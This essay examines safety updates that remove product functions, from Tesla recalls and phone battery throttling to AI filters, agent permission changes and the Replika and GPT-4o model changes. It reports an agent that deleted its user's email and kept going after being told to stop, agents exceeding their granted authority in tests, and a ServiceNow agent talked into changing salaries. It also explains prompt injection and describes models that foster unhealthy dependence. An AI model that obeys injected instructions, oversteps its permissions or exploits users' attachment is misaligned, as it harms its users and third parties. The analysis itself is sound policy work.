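In October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer that uses an update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk from a defect must file a recall. Tesla had sent out an update that helped its cars detect emergency vehicles at night, but it had not filed a recall.

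Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has complained that "recall" is the wrong word for a download. He has a point, since nobody brings a car back. But a recall filing requires the company to describe the defect, estimate how many cars have it and explain how it found out. NHTSA can then check whether the remedy works, as it began to do in April 2024 after crashes continued among cars that had received Tesla's Autopilot recall update.

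A smaller recall removed a function from Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving Beta. The function let cars roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles an hour if the system detected no one nearby and the speed limits were low. Tesla had added it on purpose in October 2020, although traffic laws require a full stop. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and turn the function off remotely. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to it.

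Tesla planned to mail owners their letters in late March, weeks after the update was due to begin. Drivers had paid thousands of dollars for the software and got nothing back for the lost function. Recall law did not entitle them to compensation, because it requires a free remedy for the defect but not payment for any function the remedy removes.

Tesla had designed the cars to make rolling stops, so the recall did not fix a bug. The rolling stop could still be a defect in law, where the test is whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk. The same distinction applies to a chatbot that a company deliberately made affectionate and later found harmful.

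In 2019, Tesla issued a battery update without a recall after cars had caught fire in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The update changed the charging and temperature settings on the Model S and Model X. Tesla described it as a precaution that would also make the batteries last longer. Some owners then found that their cars charged more slowly and had less range.

An owner sued in August 2019, and Tesla settled two years later for $1.5 million, which covered legal costs and $625 for each of 1,743 Model S cars. According to the settlement papers, the update had lowered the maximum battery voltage by about 10% for three months and by 7% for another seven months, until Tesla released a correction.

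A petition to NHTSA alleged that Tesla had used the update to hide a defect and avoid a recall. In October 2021 the agency declined to investigate further, because it knew of no fires related to fast charging in the US and none anywhere since May 2019. Owners never got an official answer on whether their cars had been defective. The lack of later fires may mean that the update worked, or that there had been little danger before it.

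### Did the hazard excuse the loss?

| Update | Danger to people | What the company disclosed at first | What owners received | Penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 4a | Fire and burns | Some loss of battery life, but not the danger | New battery, $50 or $100 credit | Recall notice in Australia |
| Pixel 6a | Fire and burns | Both | New battery, cash or credit | None in Google's programme |
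| Galaxy Note 7 | Fire and burns | Both | Refund or another phone | Recall in the US |
| iPhone | Sudden shutdowns | Fewer shutdowns, but not the slowdown | Cheaper battery, later an off switch | Fines and large settlements |
| PlayStation 3 | None that Sony described | The loss, and unspecified security concerns | Nothing at first | $3.75 million settlement |
| Tread+ | Death and injury | Both, though late on the danger | Refund, or three free months | $19 million for late reporting |
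| Tesla battery | Possible fire | A precaution, but not the size of the loss | Nothing at first | $1.5 million settlement |
| Tesla rolling stop | Crashes | Both | Nothing | Recall in the US |

In these cases, no court or regulator ordered the company to restore what it had removed. A real hazard seems to have been enough to justify an update, even on a few days' notice.

The safety reason for an update usually didn't excuse the loss of a function. Samsung gave refunds for phones it disabled, and Google replaced batteries it had limited, under recalls or programmes of their own and without a court having to decide what they owed. Tesla's removal of rolling stops is the main exception, but traffic law had never allowed drivers to make them. A chatbot subscriber who can no longer get instructions for a crime has an equally weak claim. A programmer who lost routine debugging help in Fable 5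 has a stronger claim, because she wasn't doing anything forbidden.

The heaviest penalties went to companies that concealed information. Apple paid for hiding a slowdown it could easily have explained, and Peloton paid for reporting a danger late. The PlayStation owners lost when they argued that removing the feature broke a warranty, but they had more success arguing that Sony's advertising had misled them. The Italian decision against Apple comes closest to penalizing the loss of a function itself, although poor information was also part of that finding.

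Google's two programmes suggest that being open about a safety risk need not be expensive, since Google offered the same three kinds of compensation whether or not it mentioned the fire risk. This evidence is limited, though, because most of the lawsuits settled without any admission and so don't establish what the law requires. It also comes from cases that are well known because they angered people, and companies have probably removed many minor functions without hearing a complaint.

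### Where the analogy breaks down

Because a battery has a rated capacity, engineers can calculate that a Pixel 4a lost 44% of it. Tesla's settlement could likewise state how much voltage was lost and for how long. A chatbot has no comparable measure, and the same filter can leave one subscriber unaffected while removing nearly all of the product's value for another. A flat payment like Tesla's $625 would therefore overpay the first and underpay the second.

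Batteries also wear out. Google reminded Pixel owners that their batteries were consumable parts, and few people expect a four-year-old phone to last all day. A model's weights don't degrade with use, so a real decline in its performance means someone has changed something. This makes the subscriber's complaint stronger than the phone owner's, though harder to prove.

The owner of a phone or console can often keep the old software, as tens of thousands of PlayStation owners apparently did, but a chatbot subscriber can't. But the owner has already spent hundreds of dollars on a device that may be hard to resell, whereas a monthly subscriber can leave after losing at most a few weeks' payment. The PlayStation owners based their damages on the higher price they had paid at the start. A subscriber would struggle to show a similar loss unless she had paid for a year.

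Courts may also be more tolerant when a company withdraws a service than when it disables a device. In 2022 Google ended a free version of Google Apps that it had provided to some users since 2006, and those users sued under the same California unfair-practices law that had helped the PlayStation owners. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Google's law firm, reports that a federal judge found that the contract allowed Google to end the service and that ending it was not unfair. Those users had paid nothing, so the ruling doesn't settle what a company owes a paying subscriber. But it suggests that a user of a free chatbot would struggle to win a similar case in an American court.

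Owners, though, can depend on a company much as subscribers do. Sony could make people give up Linux on consoles they owned because it controlled the network that gave those consoles much of their value. Peloton similarly made its lock depend on a subscription. A developer who builds an app on a company's model owns the app but depends on the company in a similar way.

The most important difference is that a phone's fault is separate from its function. Google could make the Pixel 6a safe, and just as useful as before, by installing a safer battery. An AI company often has no such part to replace, because the ability that helps a programmer find a vulnerability in her own code also helps an attacker find it. The company can offer money or try to build a more precise filter, but it can't restore the whole function without restoring the hazard.

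AI and hardware updates may also differ in whom they protect. A burning phone mainly threatens its owner and whoever is nearby, so the person who loses battery life also gains most of the safety. When a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, the user loses a function so that strangers are safer. Some hardware updates also protected other people, since the rolling stop endangered pedestrians as well as drivers, and the Tread+ injured children who hadn't chosen to use it. Letting the buyer decline the update makes little sense in such cases, which is an argument for compensating her instead.

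Sony's update to the PlayStation 3 is probably the closest match for a stricter AI filter. Sony took a feature away from everyone because a few people could misuse it, much as Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 blocks ordinary debugging to stop attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because misuse of the PlayStation 3 mostly threatened Sony's own control over the console, while a cyberattack can hurt anyone.

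Removing Linux also failed to keep the PlayStation secure. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow revealed a basic mistake in the console's cryptography that let outsiders calculate a secret key and run their own software. Its members said that the loss of Linux had motivated them. Unlike a voltage limit on a battery, a filter on an AI model faces attackers who look for ways around it, so an AI company may take a function from its customers and get only a few months of protection.

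## Agents that lose permissions

Tightening an agent's permissions can hurt its user much more than losing some answers to a stricter filter hurts a chatbot subscriber, because people pay for an agent to act while they do something else. When OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, it said they could schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A patch that made dots wait for approval at every step would remove much of the reason to use them.

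### How permissions work

The model inside an agent can reach a bank account or an inbox only through the surrounding software. It writes a request, such as a payment of €43 to a shop, in a format the software can read. The software checks the request against the agent's permissions, then carries it out, blocks it or asks the user.

Permissions usually take four forms. A list of allowed tools determines what the agent can do, so an agent might be able to read email but not delete it. A confirmation step makes the agent wait for the user's approval before certain actions. A spending limit caps each payment or the month's total, and a list of blocked sites keeps the agent away from pages such as online banking.

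A user can also write a rule into her instructions, but this gives weaker protection because it fails if the model loses track of the rule. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the inbox was so large that the rule apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. Without a tool for deleting email, it would have done no harm even after losing the rule.

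OpenAI uses both approaches in dots. Its page *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

### Why companies tighten them

The main security reason to remove an agent's permissions is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A page about running shoes might include an invisible instruction for visiting agents to forward their users' latest emails to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it can't always tell which instructions to obey. Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, so a company may also limit what a deceived agent can do.

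Agents also make destructive mistakes when nobody is attacking them, as Yue's did. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported that agents exceeded the authority their users granted in 19.2% of test runs. Researchers often design such tests to tempt agents into overstepping, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

An agent's actions can also harm other people, for example if a bank's agent moves customers' money. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some American banks were tightening controls on their own agents. A bank employee can therefore lose a permission even if the model's developer has changed nothing.

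### Recent changes to agents

In January 2026 OpenAI described a narrow restriction on the links ChatGPT may open. An attacker can trick an agent into loading a web address that contains the user's private data, and the attacker's server then records the address. OpenAI's safeguard lets the agent load an address automatically only if an independent web index already lists it as public. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning. Most users will lose little, because most of the pages they want an agent to read are public.

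ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, limited its agents' access after a security test in 2025 in which its own staff persuaded an agent for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, attributes this to a gap in the agent's permissions, not a failure of the model. The case fits the bug-fix view easily, since no employer wanted an agent that users could persuade to change salaries.

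Companies can avoid the dispute by launching with strict permissions and loosening them later. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents called dots make purchases. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time. Users who signed up for Wallet in November were not offered unattended shopping, so they can't complain that OpenAI took it away.

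In August 2026 Anthropic loosened permissions in Claude Code, its programming agent, by making automatic mode the default, which replaced most requests for approval with an automated check. According to Anthropic's announcement, as reported in Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the automated check caught 89%.

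Anthropic was explaining why it had removed most of the prompts, so it had a reason to show that they did little good. The software company Unless therefore seems too generous in finding these figures especially credible because they make Anthropic's own product look bad. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were presumably harmless. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to cast doubt on any patch that only adds more prompts.

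### Two views of the bargain

A company that adds a confirmation step can argue that it is fixing a fault. The user paid for an agent that follows her instructions, so one that also follows a stranger's is faulty, and she can't reasonably expect the company to keep the fault because it came with a convenience. This argument is strong when the patch affects only what an attacker could exploit, as OpenAI's restriction on links mostly does.

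The user can reply that if the company advertised an agent that would shop while she slept, a version that wakes her for approval doesn't do what she paid for. The confirmation step stops the attacker's purchases, but it also interrupts every purchase she asked for. PlayStation 3 owners made much the same complaint when Sony removed Linux support for security reasons.

The user has the better argument if the company sold the agent as able to act unattended and the new confirmation step applies to every action. The company can fairly say that it repaired a fault, but the repair also removed a function. Her argument is much weaker if the company always described confirmation as part of the product, or if the new step applies only to unusual actions, such as a first payment to an unfamiliar shop.

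### Security and functionality under the Cyber Resilience Act

EU law already distinguishes updates that make software safer from updates that change what it does. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

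An annex to the Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible" (European Union, 2024). This lets people install a security fix without accepting new functions they don't want. Separating the two is difficult when a company retrains a model, because all the changes are made to the same weights. But a confirmation step is ordinary software outside the model, so a company would struggle to justify bundling it with a redesigned shopping feature.

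The rule doesn't help a user who objects to the security fix itself. Under the Act's preamble, a security update is not a substantial modification if its sole purpose is to reduce cybersecurity risk and the product's intended purpose stays the same, even if the update changes the product's functions or performance. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to reassess the updated product as a new one.

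A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published in March, includes the example of an update that makes a second login step compulsory. Under the draft, this is not a substantial modification if the product already offered the step or the manufacturer had foreseen it, even though the update may change how people use the product. Adding a confirmation step to an agent looks similar.

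In another of the draft's examples, which supports the user's case, an update lets a message-sorting app that had been under its user's control make decisions without her. The Commission considered this a substantial modification because the app's purpose had shifted from a tool its user controls to an automated decision-maker. If adding autonomy can change a product's purpose, removing it arguably can too. The company could answer that the agent's purpose is shopping and that it still shops. The company could also avoid the problem by covering a future confirmation step in its original risk assessment.

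The Commission adopted the final guidance in July 2026. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) reports that genuine security updates are still generally not substantial modifications. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception for updates that create new or increased cybersecurity risks, for instance by materially altering data flows. A confirmation step would rarely create such risks, so a user claiming that the patched agent is a new product would have to show that its purpose had changed.

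The reason for the patch also matters. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Susceptibility to prompt injection fits this definition, but an agent's deleting an inbox because it forgot a rule doesn't clearly do so. The same confirmation step could therefore be a security update if the company adds it to stop attackers, but a functionality update if the company adds it to prevent mistakes.

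The Act covers only some hosted services. It generally doesn't cover software that runs on a company's servers and that people only access, such as a web app they open in a browser. It does cover an app that people install. It also covers the remote processing behind that app if the manufacturer developed it or had it developed and the app couldn't perform one of its functions without it. An agent could therefore fall under the Act when someone uses it through a phone app but not when she uses it in a browser, even though the same patch applies in both cases.

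The Act also expects manufacturers to let users turn off automatic updates, but that doesn't help when the company adds the confirmation step on its own server. A finding that the patched agent is not a new product under the Act settles only the security assessment. A consumer whose agent can no longer shop unattended might still be able to end her contract under Article 19, depending on how much the change harms her use.

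### Forty purchases a month

An agent that has been making 40 purchases a month unattended might, after a patch, ask its user to approve each one. If she needs a minute and a half to stop what she is doing, check the order and approve it, she spends an hour a month on approvals. If she values her time at €20 an hour, the patch costs her €20 a month, or 50 cents per purchase.

If each purchase would take her six minutes to make herself, the agent used to save her four hours a month and now saves her three. By this measure she has lost a quarter of its value. She loses more if some offers expire while purchases wait for her to wake up.

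Asking is worth the trouble when

p × L × c > t × w

Here p is the chance that a purchase is bad, through an attack or a mistake, L is the average loss from a bad purchase, and c is the share of bad purchases she notices and stops. The right-hand side is 50 cents, the time each approval takes (t) multiplied by the value of her time (w). The number of purchases doesn't appear because it multiplies both sides and cancels.

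Suppose that a bad purchase costs €100 on average. The answer then depends on how carefully she checks.

| Share of bad purchases she stops | Asking pays if more than this share are bad | Bad purchases a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.4 |
| 13.6%, as in Claude Code | 3.7% | 1.5 |

A shopper can probably spot a wrong order more easily than a programmer can spot a dangerous command, so the last row may be too pessimistic. But people get used to prompts, and someone who approves 40 orders a month may soon stop reading them.

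If 1% of purchases are bad and she stops half of them, the patch prevents €20 of losses and costs €20 of her time. An automated check that caught 89% of bad purchases would prevent €35.60 of losses and take almost none of her time, as long as it rarely blocked good purchases. If the company also asked her to approve every purchase, and she caught half of the bad ones the check missed, the prompts would prevent only another €2.20 of losses.

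A spending threshold also works better than asking every time. Suppose 35 of the purchases cost €20 each and the other five cost €660 each, so the average is still €100, and a bad purchase loses its full price. Approving the small ones takes €17.50 of her time and prevents €3.50 of losses, while approving the large ones takes €2.50 and prevents €16.50. The company could keep most of the protection by asking only about the five large purchases, and the agent could make the other 35 without her approval.

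These calculations assume a steady rate of bad purchases, but with prompt injection the rate could rise sharply within hours of an attacker finding a reliable trick. A user who hasn't been hit yet would have no way of knowing. The company can see attacks across many accounts, which is a good reason to let it require approval for everything during an attack, but a weaker reason to let it keep the requirement after it has blocked the trick.

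### Letting users set the permissions

A company could add the confirmation step as a default and let users turn it off. Someone who orders the same groceries every week could let the agent keep shopping unattended, while a more cautious user could approve every order. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec already allows some of this by letting users explicitly override the default on side effects. In February 2026 OpenAI also introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's access to the live web for people at unusual risk of attack. The setting is optional, so users who don't want the extra security don't lose any features.

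User choice works less well when somebody else pays for the mistakes. Suppose the shopper's bank refunds €90 of every €100 she loses to a bad purchase, leaving her with a €10 loss. If the prompts lead her to stop half the bad purchases, they are worth her time only when more than 10% of her purchases are bad. At a rate of 3%, the prompts take €20 worth of her time a month and save her €6, so she would sensibly turn them off, even though they would also save the bank €54.

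The bank can at least change its refund rules or refuse payments from agents. Some retailers already ban agents from their sites. An employee whose salary an agent changes, or a stranger whose private emails it forwards, has no such power and never agreed to the setting. For actions like these, the company should keep a minimum level of protection that users can't switch off. It can leave the €20 purchases to the person paying for them, up to a monthly limit.

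## How users respond when a familiar model changes

An extra confirmation step takes a shopper a minute or two, but the burden of a change in a chatbot's personality is harder to estimate. Some users describe the change as the death of a friend, while others complain that their work has suffered or that nobody consulted them.

Most of the evidence comes from two episodes. Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 after a regulator objected. This was a safety patch, though a drastic one. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, only partly for safety reasons. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

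### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy.

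Replika subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for a version that included roleplay, and had no warning that an update would change it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a companion that used to return a user's advances replied "let's change the subject" after the update. Users of the free version, who had never had roleplay, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

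On 24 March Luka, the company behind Replika, let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the old version, but did not give later customers this option. In effect, Luka treated roleplay as something only its earlier users had bought. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app remains banned there.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika's forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Daily posts rose from 93 before the update to 374 after it. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in the same months of 2022 or after a Replika update in June 2023 that added a feature.

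Software had sorted the posts by emotion. To check its labels, two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. The software had also labelled some jokes and nostalgic memories as joyful.

These users may not have seen Replika as an ordinary product. In one survey, 101 users reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. Another 120 expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from enthusiast forums.

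### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no transition period. Subscribers who returned to an old conversation got replies from GPT-5.

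Altman relented the next day, writing on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it back and added: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Free users did not get it back.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It justified the removal by saying that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities, that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if the percentage covers everyone who used ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among paying users.

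Fifteen days is hard to call plenty of notice. OpenAI later gave subscribers 90 days' notice before retiring o3, though Altman had made no such promise about that model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. OpenAI was therefore able to keep the model running longer, but chose not to for individual subscribers.

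Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and some fans used it to build their own substitutes for the ChatGPT version. But OpenAI scheduled the oldest snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the model will leave the API entirely on 14 January 2027.

The #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the weights of its retired models. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Releasing the weights would free users from depending on OpenAI, but OpenAI would be unable to apply future safety patches to the released copies.

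### How far the mood fell

De Freitas and colleagues compared the Replika and ChatGPT episodes in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing anger or sadness about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

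About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas told Boles that the study recorded people's language and made no clinical assessment. A count of words can't show whether someone who writes that they can't cope is in danger or exaggerating.

The percentages are also shares of posts, not of users. Posting on Replika's forums quadrupled after the update, so some of the rise in negative posts probably came from users who had been content enough to stay silent before. Their complaints are no less real, but the rise from 13% to 38% does not mean that a quarter of all users turned against the product.

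Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o disappeared and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised the way it ran the service. The sample is small and comes mostly from X, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But a company that reads only its English-language complaints could easily underestimate how attached its users are.

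### What the GPT-4o campaigners objected to

Two studies of #keep4o posts on X show that attachment was only one of several complaints. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which two researchers classified by hand. Wu studied 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, using GPT-4o mini to classify them by main subject, the reasons given for keeping GPT-4o and what the user demanded.

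| Concern | Main subject of post (Wu) | Reason for keeping GPT-4o (Wu) | Present in post (Lai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment and emotional support | 14.9%, together with practical uses | 36.7% | 27% |
| Work and other practical help | Included in the figure above | 11.4% | 13% |
| Rights and choice | 9.7% | 29.2% | About 16% |
| The company's response and trust in it | 15.3% | Not a separate category | Not counted |

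The columns have different denominators. Wu's percentages for subjects are shares of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, and those for reasons are shares of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason. A post could give two reasons. In Lai's sample, 6% of posts expressed both attachment to the model and dependence on it for work, and more than half fitted none of the categories the two readers used.

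People who relied on GPT-4o for work had often spent months learning how to prompt it. One of Lai's posters called it a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. This is an ordinary commercial complaint, much like the programmer's about Fable 5, and it doesn't depend on whether a person can be friends with a machine.

Wu also found that users made a demand in nearly half of the classifiable posts. In 46% of these posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. They objected to changes in how the model behaved, including routing and safety restrictions, in about 21%, and wanted a fairer transition in 12%. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1.1%, or 311 posts.

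Both studies depend on a small and vocal group. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, at about ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381. Wu's classifications are also provisional. So far Wu has checked only how the reasons were classified, using 200 posts, on which a human reader and a panel of AI models agreed moderately to well. The rough proportions are probably sound, but small differences between categories are weak evidence.

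### Does opinion recover?

GPT-5's reception later improved but did not fully recover. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 to compare opinion in equal periods before and after 35 model releases from six companies.

After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of negative posts about its models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. After the release of its successor, GPT-5.1, the negative share fell by 4.3 points and the positive share rose by 3.1. Complaints about removed features and restrictions became much less common, but narrower complaints about the product continued. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery and attribute it more to the backlash subsiding than to enthusiasm for the new model.

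The cause of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users by the time GPT-5.1 arrived, which may have calmed people down. Some of the angriest users may have stopped posting. The data also end before February 2026, when OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Over the longer term, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Almost all of the increase came from posts that would once have been neutral.

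Users sometimes respond well to a new model. When Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share of posts about its models fell by 10.5 points, apparently because programmers liked the coding tool that became widely available with it. A bad reception can also have causes other than the model's behaviour. Among the releases the researchers examined closely, the largest rise in negative posts followed DeepSeek's R1, mainly because demand was so high that people couldn't get access.

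### When the user meets "someone else"

One of Lai's posters wrote that using the new model was "seriously like meeting a new person". An argument for treating a patched chatbot as a new product can start from that experience:

1. Some users pay for a particular character, not just for answers.
2. A character can gain or lose abilities and remain the same, but not if its way of treating the user changes enough.
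3. After some patches, users no longer recognise the character.
4. The company has therefore replaced what those users bought, even if it kept the name.

Psychological research supports the second step. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which people judging whether someone was still the same person gave more weight to changes in morality and personality than to lost memories. In one of the researchers' own experiments, 320 users of AI companions imagined that their app had updated that day. Some imagined that the companion behaved as before, and others that it had turned cold, rejected their attempts to spend time together and lost interest in deep conversation.

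Participants with a companion that had turned cold seemed to see it as a different companion. Even among participants who could supposedly return to the original, those with the cold companion averaged 70 on a 100-point measure of lost identity, compared with 23 for those whose companion had not changed.

In a second experiment, with 302 users, some participants imagined an update that only made their companion better at understanding language and emotions. They agreed it was an improvement, yet their average score for lost identity was 46, compared with 18 for an unchanged companion. This is a problem for the argument, because if a feeling that the character has changed were enough to make a new product, almost any improvement to a model would create one.

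The threshold would have to be higher, and the same experiment suggests where it might be. Other participants imagined that their companion had become capable enough to talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Their score for lost identity was only somewhat higher, at 57, but they expected to mourn more, at 40 out of 100 compared with 21 for the plain improvement. Users seem to care most about changes that damage the relationship.

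Users who call a changed companion "someone else" may mean only that its qualities are different. Most users who found Replika colder after it changed could have meant just that. GPT-4o's users had more reason to mean it literally, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with another model.

Users disagree about what makes a companion the same. One of Lai's posters felt that no other model could continue the relationship with a companion called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes other users who wrote new instructions after an update or moved their companion to another company's AI. For some users, then, a companion may survive the replacement of its underlying model.

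The argument is therefore strongest for an app that sells a character. Replika advertised "The AI companion who cares", so a companion that no longer seemed to care fit that description poorly. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general assistant, although Boles cites polling in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social contact.

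### Attachment to a harmful trait

Opponents of the argument can reply that users may miss exactly what the company needed to fix, in which case their complaints show that the patch worked. In the week before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that GPT-4o's admirers blamed its successors' coldness partly on safeguards meant to detect health concerns and discourage dependent relationships.

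There is some evidence that the attachment itself does harm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observe that companies train models to win approval in brief exchanges but people use them for months, so a model may learn to exploit people's need for connection. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit. In the year after they first mentioned the app, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by similar people. The researchers used statistical methods to isolate the app's effect, but they couldn't assign people to use it at random, so people whose mental health was already getting worse may have been more likely to download it.

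This objection justifies changing the model, but not suddenly. If people depend on a chatbot, that is a reason to withdraw it more carefully. Willison relays a similar point from Casey Fiesler, a professor, about OpenAI's plan to make ChatGPT less willing to settle users' personal decisions. She thought the added caution was right, but that people who already relied on the model for such advice could suffer if they lost it without warning.

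The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who complained. Someone who used GPT-4o to write advertisements wasn't necessarily attached to its flattery. Italy was concerned that children could reach sexual content on Replika, and Luka later gave roleplay back to existing users, which suggests the company did not think the feature was too dangerous for adults. De Freitas himself thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself.

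### Are the complainants typical?

The users in these studies are almost certainly not typical. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to fewer than one in 100,000. People who join a forum about their AI companion, or post under a protest hashtag, probably care more about the AI than most users do. De Freitas expects the average user to react in the same direction but less strongly.

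The experiments partly answer this objection, because De Freitas and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a paid survey service, instead of fan forums. In the experiment with the cold companion, most participants thought of their companion as a friend and most had no subscription, but they still expected to mourn. However, they were imagining an update, and people may be bad at predicting how sad they would be.

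If a few thousand users of a general chatbot are heartbroken when the model changes, that may matter little to a court applying Article 19's objective test of harm. A company assessing safety should still take their distress into account, because even a small proportion of hundreds of millions of users can be a lot of people.

### Can grief count as a loss under the contract?

A subscriber may miss GPT-4o, but OpenAI never promised to keep it, just as a café owes nothing to a customer who grieves when it closes. Even the right to a price reduction in EU law depends on how much value the service has lost, not on how upset its users are.

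Users' grief can be evidence of what the service was for. When a companion app loses its warmth, the same change causes both the sadness and the loss of function, so a court that ignores the sadness may also overlook the lost function. Replika's users made this connection themselves, since their posts after the update mentioned refunds about five times as often as mental health.

The reply is less persuasive for GPT-4o. Few of its defenders asked for compensation. Most wanted an explanation or the old model back, and a ruling that GPT-5 was a new product would not have given them either. The people with the clearest losses might be those who depended on GPT-4o for paid work, and EU consumer law doesn't protect them.

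### Trust in the company

An angry post about an update shows a user's mood, which can differ from her trust in the product, meaning her willingness to rely on it in future. One subscriber may be furious about an update and still ask ChatGPT her tax questions the next day, while another may accept it calmly but stop relying on the product.

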